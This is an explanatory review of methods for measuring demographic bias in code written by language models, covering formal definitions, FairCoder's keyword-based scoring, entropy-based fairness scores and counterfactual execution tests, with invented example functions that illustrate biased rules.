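# Measuring demographic bias in code generated by language models: keyword matching, counterfactual execution, trained classifiers and LLM judges

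## What counts as demographic bias in generated code

Language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini write code on request, and some of that code makes decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, what an insurer charges or whether a bank lends. Generated code is demographically biased if it treats people differently by gender, race, age or another protected attribute, meaning a personal characteristic that should not affect the decision. In *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) say they were the first to show that code models produce such bias. Later studies have moved from contrived prompts to hiring, lending and insurance.

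Whether the quality of code changes with who asks for it is a separate question. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two models with 18 user personas that varied in nationality, gender and experience. On purely technical programming problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correctness fell by 1.54 percentage points on average when the prompt included a persona, while GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose by 3.4 to 5.7%.

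### From a prompt to a decision about people

In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prompt models to write a function with a given purpose, using a template that lists the attributes the function may use. GPT-4 generated 3,000 purposes, 1,000 each for income, employment and health insurance. The researchers then removed duplicates, prompts that themselves invited bias and prompts with no consequences for anyone, which left 334. The model under test returns one piece of code, called a snippet, for each prompt. The attribute list includes age and gender as well as years of experience, so the model has to choose which to use, though the prompt contains no instruction to treat people unequally.

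The simplest snippets are conditional code, which decides by written if-else rules. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FairCoder*, ask models for functions that start a job candidate at zero and add or subtract points for each attribute. Here is an invented function on that pattern:

```python
def invite_to_interview(candidate):
    score = 0
    if candidate.years_experience >= 3:
        score += 2
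    if candidate.has_degree:
        score += 1
    if candidate.gender == "male":
        score += 1
    return score >= 3
```

Other snippets contain no rule about anybody. An ML pipeline loads data on past cases, picks input columns (called features), trains a prediction model on them and lets that model decide about new cases. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, obtain both kinds of code from nearly the same prompt: one version tells the model to use conditional statements, the other to implement, say, a random forest or a logistic regression. A short pipeline for credit scoring, again invented, with all columns stored as numbers:

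```python
def score_credit(past_loans, applicant):
    features = ["income", "savings", "postcode", "race"]
    model = RandomForestClassifier(random_state=42)
    model.fit(past_loans[features], past_loans["repaid"])
    return model.predict(applicant[features])
```

The prediction model learns any association between race and risk from the old loans when the fourth line runs. No line of the code states that one race is a worse risk than another. The data may well include a column for race because, as Bui and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act encourages organisations to collect such data for auditing and for removing bias. The person who asked for the pipeline may never read it. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026) describes AI agents that generate and tune entire pipelines on their own, in the hope that doctors and other professionals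 without technical training will use them. Such users are unlikely to notice that race is in the list of columns.

### Four things a measurement may look for

Researchers who call a snippet biased may have found any of four things in it.

In one sense, code is biased if it ties a demographic term to a judgement. Liu and colleagues showed models two harmless functions, which pick out bad cars and delicious apples, followed by only the first line of a third, `find_disgusting_people(people, ethnicity)`. The code model InCoder completed it by selecting people whose ethnicity was Hispanic. The judgement can also be positive, as in code that picks the "best" people by religion. Huang and colleagues object that programmers rarely write such functions and that the resulting code makes no critical decision. This is a good objection if the aim is to predict harm from deployed software, but a weaker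 one if the aim is to learn which associations a model will put into code when prompted to judge people.

Researchers can instead check whether a decision uses a protected attribute. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for conditions on attributes such as gender that change a candidate's score, and ignores attributes that appear only in comments or variable declarations. ML pipelines usually contain no such conditions, so Bui and colleagues count an attribute as used if it is among the features. They call this a *risk* of discrimination because whether a model that takes race as an input treats races differently depends on its training data.

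Code can also be biased if its output changes when only the protected attribute changes. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, named this causal discrimination and proposed to measure it by experiment. The tester runs the software on one person, changes only that person's race, and runs it again, without considering how the code is worded.

The last possible definition of bias is unequal results across groups in a real population. If loan software approves 30% of applicants under 40 and 40% of those over 40, the ten-point gap is what Galhotra and colleagues call group discrimination. The gap depends on who applies, so nobody can calculate it from the code alone.

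Causal and group discrimination can each occur without the other. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to a random 30% of its purple applicants and to the 30% of its green applicants who have the most savings. The approval rates are equal, but the bank selects applicants differently depending on their colour. By contrast, if software uses only income and savings, changing an applicant's age alone never changes its decision, but it will still approve older people at a higher rate if they are richer. Papers on generated code sometimes mix the two ideas. Huang and colleagues cite demographic parity, which requires equal outcome rates across groups, as an inspiration for their definition of code bias, but their definition concerns a change of output for one person.

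Applied to the two example snippets, the four senses give different answers:

| What a measurement looks for | Hiring function | Credit-scoring pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| A demographic term tied to a judgement | Arguable: "male" earns a point | Absent |
| A protected attribute that the decision uses | Gender, in a written rule | Race, as a feature |
| An output that changes with that attribute alone | Yes, for some candidates | Unknown until the model has trained |
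| Unequal results across groups | Depends on who applies | Depends on the old loans and on who applies |

### The formal definition

Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, put the changed output into a formula. For a snippet f with one protected attribute, bias is present if

f(np, p) ≠ f(np, p′)

where np stands for all the attributes that are not protected, and p and p′ are two values of the protected one. In words: take a person, change nothing except the protected attribute, and run the same code again. If the decision differs, the code is biased. One differing pair is enough to establish bias, whereas fairness requires the same answer for every such pair.

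That asymmetry makes the choice of test inputs important. The hiring function gives a woman with five years' experience and no degree two points and rejects her, but it gives an otherwise identical man three points and an interview. If the candidate also has a degree, both versions pass, and without the experience, both fail. A tester who tried only graduates would therefore find nothing wrong. The choice of values for p matters too. One snippet that Rabbi and colleagues reproduce is meant to select people suited to journalism, and it accepts anyone with a journalism major except transgender people. Their test detects this because it includes a transgender person, whereas comparing only a man with a woman would miss it.

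The formula doesn't account for how many people a biased rule affects. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, make the same comparison on credit-risk functions, but they call a function biased only if changing the attribute alters the outcome for at least 10% of the people in a dataset. They based this threshold loosely on the four-fifths rule, a 1978 US guideline that treats a group's acceptance rate below 80% of the reference group's as a sign of indirect discrimination. That rule compares groups, whereas their threshold counts individuals, and they concede that no theory determines the right figure. If 5% of applicants have the experience but lack a degree, the hiring function is biased under the formula but falls below the 10% threshold.

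The formula also doesn't determine which attributes belong in p. Huang and colleagues include education in their list of protected attributes, so by their definition the line in the hiring function that rewards a degree is biased. Rabbi and colleagues treat education as relevant when the task is to judge suitability for an occupation, and age as relevant when it is to issue a licence. Both choices are defensible, but bias rates from the two studies can't be compared without checking which attributes each study treats as protected.

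### Counting biased snippets, and checking the count

To compare models, researchers turn verdicts on single snippets into a rate. The Code Bias Score (CBS), which Liu and colleagues introduced, is the number of snippets that a method marks as biased divided by the number of snippets:

CBS = N_b / N

If a method marks 30 of 100 functions as biased, the CBS is 30%. Later papers kept the name but changed what they count as biased, and some also changed which snippets they include in N.

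The CBS is only as reliable as the method used to flag biased snippets. To check a method, people read a sample of snippets and label the biased ones by hand. Suppose they find 30 biased snippets among 100, and the method flags 25, of which 20 are on their list. Precision, the share of flagged snippets that are truly biased, is 20 out of 25, or 80%. Recall, the share of truly biased snippets that the method flags, is 20 out of 30, or about 67%. The method's CBS of 25% is close to the true 30%, despite five false alarms and ten misses, because the two kinds of error partly cancel when only the total is counted.

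Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can also mislead when bias is rare. Huang and colleagues compared their test with hand labels on code from Google's PaLM 2, attribute by attribute. The test found 141 cases of bias, missed 12, raised no false alarms and correctly passed 2,185 cases, so its precision was 100% and its recall 92%. A method that never flagged anything would have had 93% accuracy on the same cases, despite a recall of zero.

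Hand labels also depend on a definition of bias. The two annotators in that study judged whether different values of an attribute lead to different results, and they agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.9). In the study by Bui and colleagues, one author marked which attributes influenced the decision in 126 snippets. If a pipeline includes race among its features but the trained model ignores it, race could be marked under the second instruction but not under the first.

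### Fairness through unawareness, and proxies

The search for attributes that a decision uses is based on an older rule called fairness through unawareness. As Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) define it in *Counterfactual Fairness*, an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use any protected attribute in making the decision. Both the hiring function and the credit-scoring pipeline break this rule, the first in one line and the second in one word. The rule is convenient for measuring generated code because checking it requires neither training data nor a population of applicants.

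Deleting that word might not remove the bias, because the pipeline would still have the postcode. A proxy is an attribute that is not protected but correlates with one that is. Where people of different races live in different places, a postcode is a proxy for race. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. If people of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents, they pay more even though the insurer never used race.

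How well the remaining columns predict the protected attribute varies widely between datasets. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained a classifier to make this prediction. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.98 for race in data on crime in US communities, 0.93 for gender in the Adult income data, 0.79 for age in a German credit dataset and 0.69 for race in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending.

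The leak does damage when past decisions were unfair. Ceccon and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the Adult training set as low earners, then trained a model without gender as an input. The gap between the shares of high-earning men and women that the model correctly identified grew from 8 to 21 percentage points, and to 55 when they relabelled all the high-earning women. In COMPAS, where the proxies are weak, relabelling the disadvantaged group in the same way made no significant difference.

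The formula f(np, p) ≠ f(np, p′) does not detect any of this. Once race is removed from the pipeline, no line reads it, so changing an applicant's race cannot change the output. Kusner and colleagues designed the criterion of counterfactual fairness for this situation. It holds constant only what race does not influence and changes the rest, such as the address or the colour of the car, to what it would have been if the applicant were of another race. This requires a causal model of how race affects everything else, which is a strong assumption. Counterfactual tests on generated code are usually simpler and change one input while keeping all the others fixed.

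Requiring code to avoid proxies as well would go too far. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that nearly every commonly used variable correlates to some degree with membership of a protected group, and that some of these variables, such as education in hiring, may be legitimate grounds for a decision. The paper also argues that ignoring a protected attribute can itself be unfair. It gives the example of pretrial detention, where risk estimates that leave out gender would keep relatively low-risk women in jail and release higher-risk men.

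A protected attribute in a snippet is therefore a reason to check it for bias, but a snippet without one can also be biased. Bui and colleagues accept that a pipeline may have good reason to use race, for instance to correct a bias in the data, but they want the justification to be explicit. They read 180 generated pipelines that included protected attributes and found no fairness technique in any of them. Half of these pipelines had been generated under instructions not to use such attributes.

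## Matching attribute names and decision rules in the code's text

The simplest way to look for bias in a snippet is to search its text for the names of protected attributes. An invented function that scores scholarship applicants shows how this goes wrong:

```python
def score_applicant(a):
    # Do not consider gender or race.
    age = a.age
    score = 0
    if a.average_grade >= 70:
        score += 2
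    if a.sx == 1:
        score += 1
    return score
```

A search for "gender", "race" and "age" finds all three words, but every match is a false positive. "Gender" and "race" appear only in a comment, which has no effect when the code runs. The code assigns a value to the variable `age` but never uses it, and the letters "age" also appear in `average_grade`. The search misses the one biased rule because the sex column is named `sx`.

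A program can easily strip out comments, match whole words only and keep a list of alternative names. Discarding a match on `age` is harder, because the program has to determine whether a value affects the score.

Word lists have the same trouble with ordinary prose. Sun and colleagues applied one to the reasoning models write before their code. Measured against another language model's labels, it had 64% precision and 75% recall. Matching the word "gender" doesn't distinguish reasoning that warns against using gender from reasoning that bases a decision on it.

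### How FairCoder reads a scoring rule

FairCoder gets round the problem by making the code predictable. Du and colleagues first show the model a finished function that scores a doctor on medical knowledge, communication skills, compassion and problem solving. Each rule in it has a condition on one line and the points on the next. The model then has to write a similar function for another case, from a list that mixes protected attributes with relevant ones. The benchmark covers 540 occupations, 320 university majors and 95 medical treatments. Suppose a model returns this for nurses:

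```python
def evaluate_nurse(candidate):
    score = 0
    if candidate.communication_skills >= 8:
        score += 2
    if candidate.gender == "male":
        score += 3
    elif candidate.gender == "female":
        score += 1
    return score
```

Du and colleagues call their extraction function `get_score`. For gender, it works through the snippet as follows:

1. It finds every line that contains the attribute's name, here the two conditions on gender.
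2. It applies regular expressions, which are patterns that describe a form of text, to extract the group from each of those lines: "male", then "female".
3. It reads the points added or subtracted on the line below: 3, then 1.
4. It adds the points to each group's total and returns one score per group: male 3, female 1.

The rule on communication skills doesn't affect the result because it doesn't name the attribute. The comment and the unused variable in the scholarship function wouldn't affect it either, since no points follow them. Sun and colleagues, who reuse `get_score`, also merge different spellings of a group and give zero points to any group that the code leaves out.

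Bui and colleagues describe such methods as "simple keyword matching to check whether certain scores increase", and Du and colleagues use the term "keyword matching" themselves. The term is fair, because the algorithm Du and colleagues publish goes through lines of text without building a syntax tree, the structured form into which a parser turns a program. But unlike a keyword search, which only reports that a word is present, `get_score` reports which group gains and by how many points.

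Matching line by line is harder when a model departs from the format. Sun and colleagues reproduce a function for admitting students to a computer teacher education programme. The model's reasoning included a warning against disadvantaging any group, yet its code gave a point to anyone who was male or whose race was "minority" or "underrepresented". A syntax tree represents this as one condition with two parts, leading to one addition, but in the text the condition runs over two lines, so the word "gender" is two lines away from the point. "Minority" is also not one of the benchmark's four racial groups (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic). Du and colleagues wrote a large set of regular expressions to handle such departures.

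### From points to a single fairness score

FairCoder summarises the extracted points in two numbers. The refusal rate R is the share of answers that do not use the protected attribute:

R = N₀ / N

where N₀ is the number of such answers and N the number of all answers. The name is a little misleading, because a model can write a complete function and still count as refusing if the function ignores gender.

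The preference entropy E measures how evenly the points are spread when a model does use the attribute. If K groups receive the points s₁ to s_K, each group's share is

pᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + … + s_K)

and the entropy, scaled so that its maximum is 1, is

E = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

E is 1 when the groups get equal points and 0 when one group gets all of them. In the nurse function, men get 75% of the points and women 25%, so E is about 0.81.

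That sounds close to fair for a rule that gives men three times as many points. Entropy depends on the ratio between the groups' points, but a hiring decision depends on the gap. A function that gave men 11 points and women 9 would have the same two-point gap, but its entropy would be 0.99. Zero and negative points don't yield usable shares, so Sun and colleagues shift all the scores up until the lowest is just above zero. A function that gives men 2 points and women none then has an entropy near 0, even though it ranks every pair of candidates exactly as the nurse function does, with one point fewer for everybody.

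Du and colleagues combine the two numbers as

FairScore = R + E − R·E

If a model ignores gender in 60% of its answers and otherwise writes rules like the one for nurses, its FairScore is 0.6 + 0.81 − 0.49, or about 0.92. Sun and colleagues follow FairCoder's method but replace the refusal rate with a bias rate, the share of snippets that give any two groups different points. Their composite has nearly the same name:

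Fairness Score = (1 − bias rate) × E

If all the snippets that use gender treat men and women unequally, the bias rate is 0.4 and the Fairness Score is 0.6 × 0.81, or about 0.49.

The reason for the disagreement shows when FairScore is rearranged:

1 − FairScore = (1 − R) × (1 − E)

The score falls short of perfect by how often the model uses the attribute, multiplied by how lopsided the points are when it does. A model therefore does well if either number is small. The Fairness Score instead multiplies how rarely the model uses the attribute by how even the points are, so a model needs both to do well. The table compares the composites for the nurse example, two invented models, and GPT-4o's handling of age in hiring. For GPT-4o, Du and colleagues report R = 0.92 and E = 0.05. Every snippet that uses the attribute is assumed to be unequal.

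| Case | Uses the attribute | Entropy | FairScore | Fairness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse example | 40% | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Invented model A | 10% | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Invented model B | 50% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o, age in hiring | 8% | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.05 |

FairScore ranks model A just above model B, but the Fairness Score ranks model A far below model B. GPT-4o rarely used age, but when it did, it gave nearly all the points to one age group.

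FairScore is easier to interpret, because its shortfall from 1 is roughly how lopsided an average answer is expected to be. It is also lenient, since a model that used gender in every function, at 3 points to 1, would still score 0.81. The Fairness Score would give that model 0, but it would also give 0 to a model that wrote one completely one-sided function in a hundred. The rate and the entropy are more informative when read separately.

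### The check against human labels

To test `get_score`, Du and colleagues randomly selected 25 snippets from each of eight models, and people labelled all 200 as biased or unbiased. The function's results matched the human labels on 96% of the snippets, with about eight errors. GPT-4o's answers matched on 68% when it was given a list of the protected attributes and asked whether the code used any of them to add or subtract points.

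This is a strong result for code that follows the benchmark's format. But the accuracy figure doesn't show whether the eight errors were missed rules or false alarms, and a missed rule makes a model look fairer by raising its refusal rate. The labels were also only yes or no, so they test whether `get_score` detects biased snippets, but not whether it extracts the right number of points for each group, which the entropy depends on.

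### What FairCoder found in functions and in unit tests

Du and colleagues ran the benchmark on eleven models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, all now several generations old. The table gives the models' average results for writing functions.

| Decision and attribute | Refusal rate | Entropy | FairScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: gender | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Hiring: race | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Hiring: age | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
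| Admission: gender | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Admission: race | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Admission: parents' degree | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Admission: parents' income | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Treatment: gender | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Treatment: race | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Treatment: insurance | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Treatment: income | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.77 |

The models were best at avoiding race, particularly in admissions, and much worse at avoiding family background. More than a third of the admission functions used parents' income, usually favouring applicants from richer families, and most models gave more points to applicants whose parents had advanced degrees. In hiring, models used age about as rarely as gender, but their scoring by age was far more lopsided, mostly favouring younger applicants. Du and colleagues don't count age as a protected attribute for medical treatment because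 they accept that it can matter there.

`get_score` returns points per group, so it also shows which group the code favoured, and this was often not the one a reader might expect. Most models gave higher treatment priority to Black women and to patients on low incomes. For occupations where most workers are women, all models but one favoured female candidates. For occupations where most workers are men, CodeLlama tended to follow the stereotype, but the GPT models gave women extra points, and their output explained that this promoted gender diversity. Entropy is the same whichever group is favoured, so someone who thinks that a poorer patient or an under-represented candidate may deserve extra points also has to check which group receives them.

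Llama 2 and CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code, used protected attributes about equally often, with average refusal rates of 0.75 and 0.76. But CodeLlama's rules were much more one-sided, with an average entropy of 0.07 compared with 0.45 for Llama 2, a difference that refusal rates alone would not show.

The other half of FairCoder concerns unit tests, the small examples that programmers write to check whether a function works. For instance, the model is given a function that estimates a patient's risk of HIV from their symptoms, and has to invent patients to test the function on. The 18 topics cover four illnesses, ten personality traits such as leadership and sympathy, and four social matters such as owning property. The extraction script counts how often the invented people belong to each group, instead of reading points.

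Models included demographic attributes far more often when writing test cases. GPT-4o left race out of every hiring function, but out of only 63% of its test cases on average. It left gender out of 96% of hiring functions and 42% of test cases. All eleven models made their HIV patients predominantly male, and most made them Black. Average gender entropy, which is lower when one gender dominates, was 0.11 for HIV patients and 0.66 for cancer patients. Models also tended to invent men for leadership roles and women for nurturing ones.

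Du and colleagues conclude that models are more biased when they write tests than when they write functions, but the two kinds of bias aren't closely comparable. A function that deducts points from women affects every woman it is used to score, whereas making a test patient male doesn't directly affect anyone. An even split of test patients between groups isn't always the right target either, since some illnesses are more common in one group. The result is better evidence of a model's associations than of which task produces more bias. It still matters in practice, because programmers who test a diagnostic function only on men won't notice if it fails for women.

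### Does reasoning before coding reduce bias?

Sun and colleagues used `get_score` to test whether models write less biased code if they reason first. They gave FairCoder's tasks to nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, listing the attributes in ten different orders for each prompt and never mentioning fairness. Each model wrote the functions both directly and after reasoning. Five of the models are not built to reason at length, so the researchers added "Let's think step-by-step!" to their prompts to elicit reasoning. The other four reason by default, so the researchers suppressed this reasoning in the direct condition.

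Reasoning lowered the average bias rate from 0.64 to 0.40, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.012). The rate fell in all three settings, from 0.42 to 0.25 in hiring, from 0.64 to 0.37 in admissions and from 0.81 to 0.54 in medical treatment. The average entropy barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.83, so the functions that were still biased were no more even-handed than before.

The average hides large differences between models:

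| Model | Reasoning | Bias rate, direct | Bias rate, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | Prompted | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Prompted | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-32B | Built in | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Prompted | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-14B | Built in | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Prompted | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Built in | 0.47 | 0.46 |
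| Qwen3-8B | Built in | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that prompted reasoning reduces bias more than built-in reasoning does. The evidence for this is weak, because the comparison includes only four models with built-in reasoning, and one of them improved more than almost any other model.

A more serious doubt is that the four models at the top of the table, whose bias fell most, also lost the most code quality. The researchers scored quality from 0 to 1 with PyLint, a tool that checks Python for likely errors and poor style without running it. Llama2-13B dropped from 0.80 to 0.27, CodeLlama-7B from 0.47 to 0.14, Qwen3-32B from 0.83 to 0.47 and DeepSeek-Coder-7B from 0.73 to 0.55. None of the other five models lost more than a few hundredths, but their average bias rate fell only from 0.61 to 0.56.

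Sun and colleagues suggest that thinking about fairness distracts the models from writing sound code. The way bias is measured could also explain the result, because a snippet in which `get_score` finds no rule counts as unbiased. A model that stops halfway through a function, or garbles it, can therefore lower its bias rate without becoming fairer. Counting only complete functions would help separate the two explanations.

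Further experiments on Llama-3.1-8B show the same pattern. Raising the limit on its reasoning from 64 to 2,048 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) lowered the bias rate from 0.56 to 0.35 and quality from 0.63 to 0.46. More random sampling also lowered both. Moving the protected attributes from the front of the list to the back reduced the bias rate from 0.50 to 0.44, with a much smaller loss of quality. These changes had little effect on Qwen3-8B. Reasoning probably makes some models leave out protected attributes more often, but the fall from 0.64 to 0.40 likely overstates the effect.

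### What reading the text catches and misses

Matching decision rules in the code's text takes very little computation and needs no training data or calls to another model. Du and colleagues publish reusable extraction scripts, one for functions and another for test cases. The code also doesn't have to run, which helps because generated functions may contain errors or expect inputs in an unspecified form. For example, one function may compare a candidate's age with the number 40 and another with the word "elder". To run them, a tester has to supply the right kind of value to each, but a matcher reads the value from the condition.

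Sun and colleagues also prefer matching because test cases may not trigger every branch of the code that matters. A matcher would find the gender rule in the earlier interview function no matter which candidates a tester tried. The advantage is greater when a biased rule sits inside another condition and applies only to, say, applicants over 60 with a doctorate, because few testers would think to include such a person.

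Matching rules in the code's text can produce false alarms, because a rule may not change any decision. If a function adds a point for men but invites everyone with at least one point, and all candidates already have two, the extra point makes no difference. This is rarely a problem in FairCoder, where the functions return the score itself, but it would matter more for functions that return yes or no.

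The greater weakness is that the method depends on code being written in a particular way. Suppose the nurse function gave men 3 points and then used a plain `else` to give everyone else 1. The line with `else` doesn't contain the word "gender", so the published algorithm would find no points for women. With their score set to zero, the entropy would drop from 0.81 to nearly 0, although the function treats men and women exactly as before. A model could also store the points in a lookup table, multiply the score by 1.2 or reject a group outright without any score, and each of these forms needs its own pattern. An ML pipeline contains even less for the matcher to find. In the credit-scoring example, "race" appears in a list of columns with no points after it, so `get_score` would count the snippet as a refusal to use race. Bui and colleagues raise the opposite risk for simpler keyword searches,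 which may count an attribute as used when the pipeline names its column but later drops it.

A low bias rate on scoring functions may also be a poor guide to bias in other kinds of code. Sun and colleagues built a method that detects biased reasoning with a trained detector and rewrites it before the model writes its code. On FairCoder's tasks, the method cut Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's bias rate from 0.58 to 0.09. When they applied it without retraining to 32 tasks from another benchmark, the share of biased programs fell only from 60.0% to 54.4%. Those tasks included decisions on housing and public benefits, and attributes such as religion and marital status. The unfamiliar tasks and attributes probably account for much of the difference.

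A matcher finds only the attributes on its list, so it misses rules that use a proxy such as a postcode. Sun and colleagues note that detecting such rules would require assumptions about each domain, so they call their bias rate a conservative estimate of explicit bias. The rate is conservative in that it misses proxies and unfamiliar code forms, but it isn't a strict lower bound, because some of the rules the matcher counts may never alter a decision.

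## Running the code with one attribute changed

A counterfactual test compares only a function's outputs for two people who differ in one protected attribute, so the wording of the code doesn't affect the result. The nurse function favours men whether it contains `elif candidate.gender == "female"`, a plain `else` or a lookup table, and scoring a man and an otherwise identical woman reveals the bias in all three versions. The test can detect bias only if the code runs and the inputs include people for whom a biased rule takes effect.

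### From a snippet to its test cases

Huang and colleagues automated such tests for conditional code. They gave their 334 prompts to PaLM 2, Claude Instant, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo, and collected five functions per prompt from each model. Here is an invented function modelled on one of their examples:

```python
def assess_employability(age, education, experience):
    if 30 <= age <= 50 and education in ("Master", "PhD") and experience >= 5:
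        return "high"
    return "low"
```

Their program would test it for age bias as follows:

1. It parses the code into a syntax tree and extracts the function's name and its parameters: age, education and experience.
2. It collects the values in the code for each parameter, here 30 and 50 for age, "Master" and "PhD" for education, and 5 for experience.
3. It adds values from snippets that models wrote for related prompts. Suppose these supply the ages 20 and 60, the levels "High school" and "Bachelor", and 1 and 2 years of experience. The pools then hold four ages, four levels of education and three lengths of experience.
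4. It forms every pair of ages and combines each pair with every level of education and every length of experience.
5. It runs the function on both members of each pair and asserts that the outputs are equal. A single failed assertion marks the function as biased by age.

Four ages make six pairs, so there are 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 tests. Eight fail, because four of the six pairs compare an age inside the favoured range with one outside it, and age only affects the result for candidates who have five years' experience and either a master's degree or a PhD.

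If a function contains syntax errors or crashes, two people read the code and judge whether it is biased, ignoring any other faults in the logic. A senior colleague settles disagreements. This human review rarely made a difference. For example, the automated tests found 173 of the 174 GPT-4-turbo functions with age bias.

Because of the third step, the verdict on a snippet depends partly on what else the models wrote. If no other snippet had supplied the ages 20 and 60, the program would have compared only 30 with 50. Both lie inside the favoured range, so the function would have passed.

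### Missed rules and the cost of finding them

These tests had perfect precision on PaLM 2's code when checked against hand labels, but that was almost guaranteed. An assertion fails when the output changes after one attribute is changed, which is what the definition counts as bias. A false alarm could arise only if something else changed the output, such as a random number in the code.

Huang and colleagues trace some of the 12 misses to the pool of ages, which contained nothing above 65. A function with the condition `age > 65` would add 65 to the pool, but no age in the pool would satisfy the condition, so every test would pass. When the researchers added values from three datasets of US census records, recall rose from 92% to 100%. Testing time rose from 57.15 seconds to 3,958.84 seconds (about 66 minutes), and they left the larger pools switched off by default.

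The time grows so fast because the pools multiply. If the protected attribute has n values and the other pools have m₁, m₂ and so on, then

number of tests = C(n, 2) × m₁ × m₂ × …

where C(n, 2) = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. Doubling each pool in the example, to 8, 8 and 6 values, gives 28 × 8 × 6 = 1,344 tests, nearly 19 times as many. For a function with eight attributes, doubling every pool multiplies the number of tests by more than 500.

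Some of this computation is avoidable. The 72 tests involve only 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 different candidates, and the 1,344 tests only 384, so a program that stores each output needs to run the function only once per candidate. Instead of using values from whole datasets, a tester could also add one value on either side of each threshold in the code, such as 64 and 66, which would be enough to expose the rule about people over 65. The number of combinations would still multiply with each added attribute, though, and an ML pipeline also has to train a model before it can decide about anyone.

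Sun and colleagues are right that tests can miss branches of the code, but on PaLM 2's functions this caused the tests to miss only 8% of the biased cases. PaLM 2 produced the fewest biased functions of the five models. Recall might be lower on code with more deeply nested conditions.

### Measuring bias over repeated runs

A model can return a different function each time it receives the same prompt. Huang and colleagues therefore supplement the CBS with two rates over K runs. If bᵢ is the number of biased functions among the K that a model writes for prompt i, and N is the number of prompts, then

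CBS_U@K = (number of prompts with bᵢ ≥ 1) / N

CBS_I@K = (number of prompts with bᵢ = K) / N

U stands for union and I for intersection. CBS_U@5 is the share of prompts that produced at least one biased function in five runs, and CBS_I@5 is the share that produced a biased function every time. The results for age are now mainly of historical interest, since all five models are several generations old:

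| Model | CBS | CBS_U@5 | CBS_I@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 11.98% | 25.75% | 5.99% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 23.95% | 63.17% | 2.69% |
| Claude Instant | 34.13% | 66.77% | 5.39% |
| GPT-4 | 39.52% | 74.55% | 11.68% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 52.10% | 84.13% | 18.26% |

GPT-4-turbo showed age bias in 52.10% of its functions, but the rate varied by prompt. Over five runs, 84.13% of prompts produced at least one biased function and 18.26% produced five. If every prompt had the same 52.10% chance of producing a biased function, those figures would be about 97% and 4%. Some prompts therefore led to age-biased functions almost every time, while about one in six produced none in five runs. Most prompts fell in between, so one unbiased function is weak evidence that the next will be unbiased too.

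Race bias was much rarer, at under 3% for every model. GPT-4-turbo's CBS was 34.13% for gender and 31.14% for region.

Small gaps between models' scores mean little, because rewording the prompt can change a score substantially. Across five prompts with nearly the same meaning, GPT-3.5-turbo's CBS for gender ranged from 25.68% to 44.71%. PaLM 2's low scores may also reflect faulty code rather than less bias. Only a third of its functions did what the prompt asked, compared with about 60% for the GPT models, and a function that returns the same answer for everyone passes every counterfactual test.

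### Building the tests from the task

*Bias Unveiled* (Ling, Rabbi et al., 2025) avoids extracting values from generated code by fixing the attributes and their possible values in advance, in a task definition. Its testing framework, Solar, uses the definition to create both the prompt and the tests. The prompt is an unfinished Python class, `Person`, with the possible values in comments, and the model has to complete one method, such as `suitable_for_journalist`. The tests create `Person` objects that differ only in one attribute, such as gender, call the method on each and check that the results match.

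Solar takes its test values from the task definition, so it can catch rules that exclude a group without naming it. Suppose a function accepts anyone whose gender is in the list `("male", "female")`. If the test values came from the generated code, they would include only those two genders, and the function would pass unless another snippet supplied a third. Solar also tests a non-binary person because the task definition lists one. Since the model has to fit its code into a given class, only about 1% of the snippets failed to run.

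The tasks come from SocialBias-Bench, a benchmark of 343 tasks on social benefits, university admissions and awards, staff development, health programmes, licences, hobbies and occupations. The tests cover seven dimensions: race, age, gender, religion, marital status, employment status and education. If one of these is relevant to a task, the definition lists it as relevant instead of protected. Solar tests every combination of values. The groups that Ling and colleagues list for the seven dimensions give 5⁵ × 4² = 50,000 combinations, not counting attributes specific to the task.

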